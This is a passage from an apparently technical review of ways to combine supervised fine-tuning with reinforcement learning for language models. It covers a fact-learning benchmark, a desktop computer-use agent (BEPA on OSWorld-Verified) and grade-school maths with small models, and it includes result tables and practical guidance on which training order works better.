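| LUFFY | 35.2 | 9.6 | 16.4 | 20.4 | 29.6 |
| Golden-GRPO | 52.5 | 21.2 | 31.7 | 35.1 | 43.7 |

On BLANK, SFT followed by GRPO ended below the untrained model's 4.3%. A model can sometimes find the solution to a mathematics problem by chance, but it can't work out the nationality of a person it has never read about. If SFT hasn't made a fact retrievable, every rollout fails and the answer has to come from outside the model. LUFFY supplies the answer, but its ratio leaves almost no gradient on very unlikely answers. Golden-GRPO avoids this by using a plain SFT gradient, and its lead is consistent with what Lv and colleagues found on prompts that a small model always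 failed.

The comparison with more SFT is less even. The model wrote the second set of questions itself, and Hou and colleagues chose them for coverage over quality, noting that such noisy questions could mislead SFT. Self-Tuning, a separate SFT method with its own training data, averaged 24.3% on BLANK and recalled single facts slightly better than Golden-GRPO. Training the SFT methods for up to 50 epochs did not close the gap on COUNTER. But with Llama 3.2 3B, the lead over Self-Tuning on COUNTER was only 3.2 points.

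### Few traces from an expert unlike the policy

Expert traces for agents that operate a computer are laborious to collect, because someone has to run an expert system on each task and check the result. In *From Off-Policy to On-Policy*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 115 such traces for training UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model that reads screenshots and issues mouse and keyboard actions. The traces came from Agent S2, a system of several cooperating components. They included planning notes and actions that UI-TARS doesn't have, so the researchers first converted them to the model's format.

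They trained on 128 tasks from the OSWorld-Verified benchmark and tested on all 369. Most of the held-out tasks were ones that neither the expert nor the untrained model could solve. The table gives average success rates in per cent, with the overall figure from three runs:

| Training | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 5.7 | 22.9 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | 5.3 | 23.6 |
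| SFT, then RL | 39.4 | 1.7 | 14.7 |
| RL with an SFT loss | 53.6 | 3.5 | 20.9 |
| LUFFY | 65.4 | 2.2 | 24.1 |
| BEPA | 73.2 | 10.3 | 32.1 |

Adding the SFT loss to RL beat the sequential pipeline by 6 points, but both did worse than the original model. LUFFY improved on the training tasks and got worse on other tasks. The SFT stage had made the policy nearly deterministic, and RL had limited success in restoring exploration. Memorised click sequences also often no longer matched the screen because of pop-ups and changes to web pages.

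In BEPA, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, a language model summarises each expert trace as a plan, and UI-TARS carries out the plan itself. This produced 88 successful traces in the model's own style. During RL, BEPA inserts one of these traces only when all eight rollouts fail. Whenever the policy solves a task, BEPA replaces the stored trace for that task with the newer success. Using the same off-policy rule with the converted expert traces gave 23.9%, so making the traces resemble the policy's own behaviour added about 8 points on this task. The other mixed methods beat SFT followed by RL by a similar margin, 6 to 9 points.

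### Returning failures to the supervised stage

The sequential pipeline can also handle unsolved prompts without mixing the losses. In *Learning What to Learn*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama 3.2 1B-Instruct, using 7,473 grade-school problems. After SFT, they remove from the RL set every problem that has no successful rollout. A stronger model then finds the earliest mistake in one failed attempt at each one, supplies the correct next step and writes a short solution. All of this becomes data for another round of SFT.

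| Training after the initial SFT | Qwen, average accuracy (%) | Llama, average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on all problems | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| GRPO without the unsolved problems | 44.2 | 41.7 |
| The same, with the unsolved problems returned to SFT | 45.3 | 43.0 |

More than half of the improvement comes from removing the unsolved problems, which leaves more of each batch for problems that produce a reward gradient. The rest comes from the added supervision. A second full round raised the averages to 49.7% and 48.5%.

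GRPO applied directly to the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models scored 44.1% and 39.2%, so the initial SFT stage had lowered Qwen's score by two points and had not improved Llama's. He et al. found that small models learn poorly from a strong model's long solutions to hard problems, and that much of their final score depends on rewriting those solutions into smaller steps. They did not compare their method with any that mixes supervision into RL.

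### Which conditions favour which order

The case for running SFT first is clearest when the base model rarely solves the RL prompts and tens of thousands of good traces are available. Both Llama comparisons meet these conditions, and in both, the mixed methods scored below SFT alone. With a stronger base model, SFT followed by RL still beats mixing, but only by a few points, and that lead is partly due to heavier supervised training.

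A separate supervised stage is harder to justify when expert data is scarce, particularly if the model already has a working style that the traces would disrupt. CHORD's lead and the desktop agent's losses were both observed in such models. Zhang and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was unstable under SFT followed by RL, while CHORD's token weights kept training stable. They accept that a weak model with more and better expert data might do better with a method that relies on SFT. When they replaced DeepSeek-R1 with a weaker expert that writes more like the policy, the sequential pipeline and CHORD's decaying schedule could gain more, although CHORD stayed ahead. With few traces, RL alone is also worth comparing, since it beat the sequential pipeline on the desktop tasks and on one of the two very small models.

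Before choosing a method, a developer can sample several rollouts per RL prompt from the SFT model to see how many prompts still have no successful rollout. After a sound SFT stage, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started RL with a reward above 80%, so few prompts needed help from expert traces. In training on new facts, nearly every prompt needed help, and mixing after SFT gave by far the best result. The main alternative is more SFT on the failed prompts, but nobody has compared it with mixing from the same SFT model, with the same new traces and equal compute.
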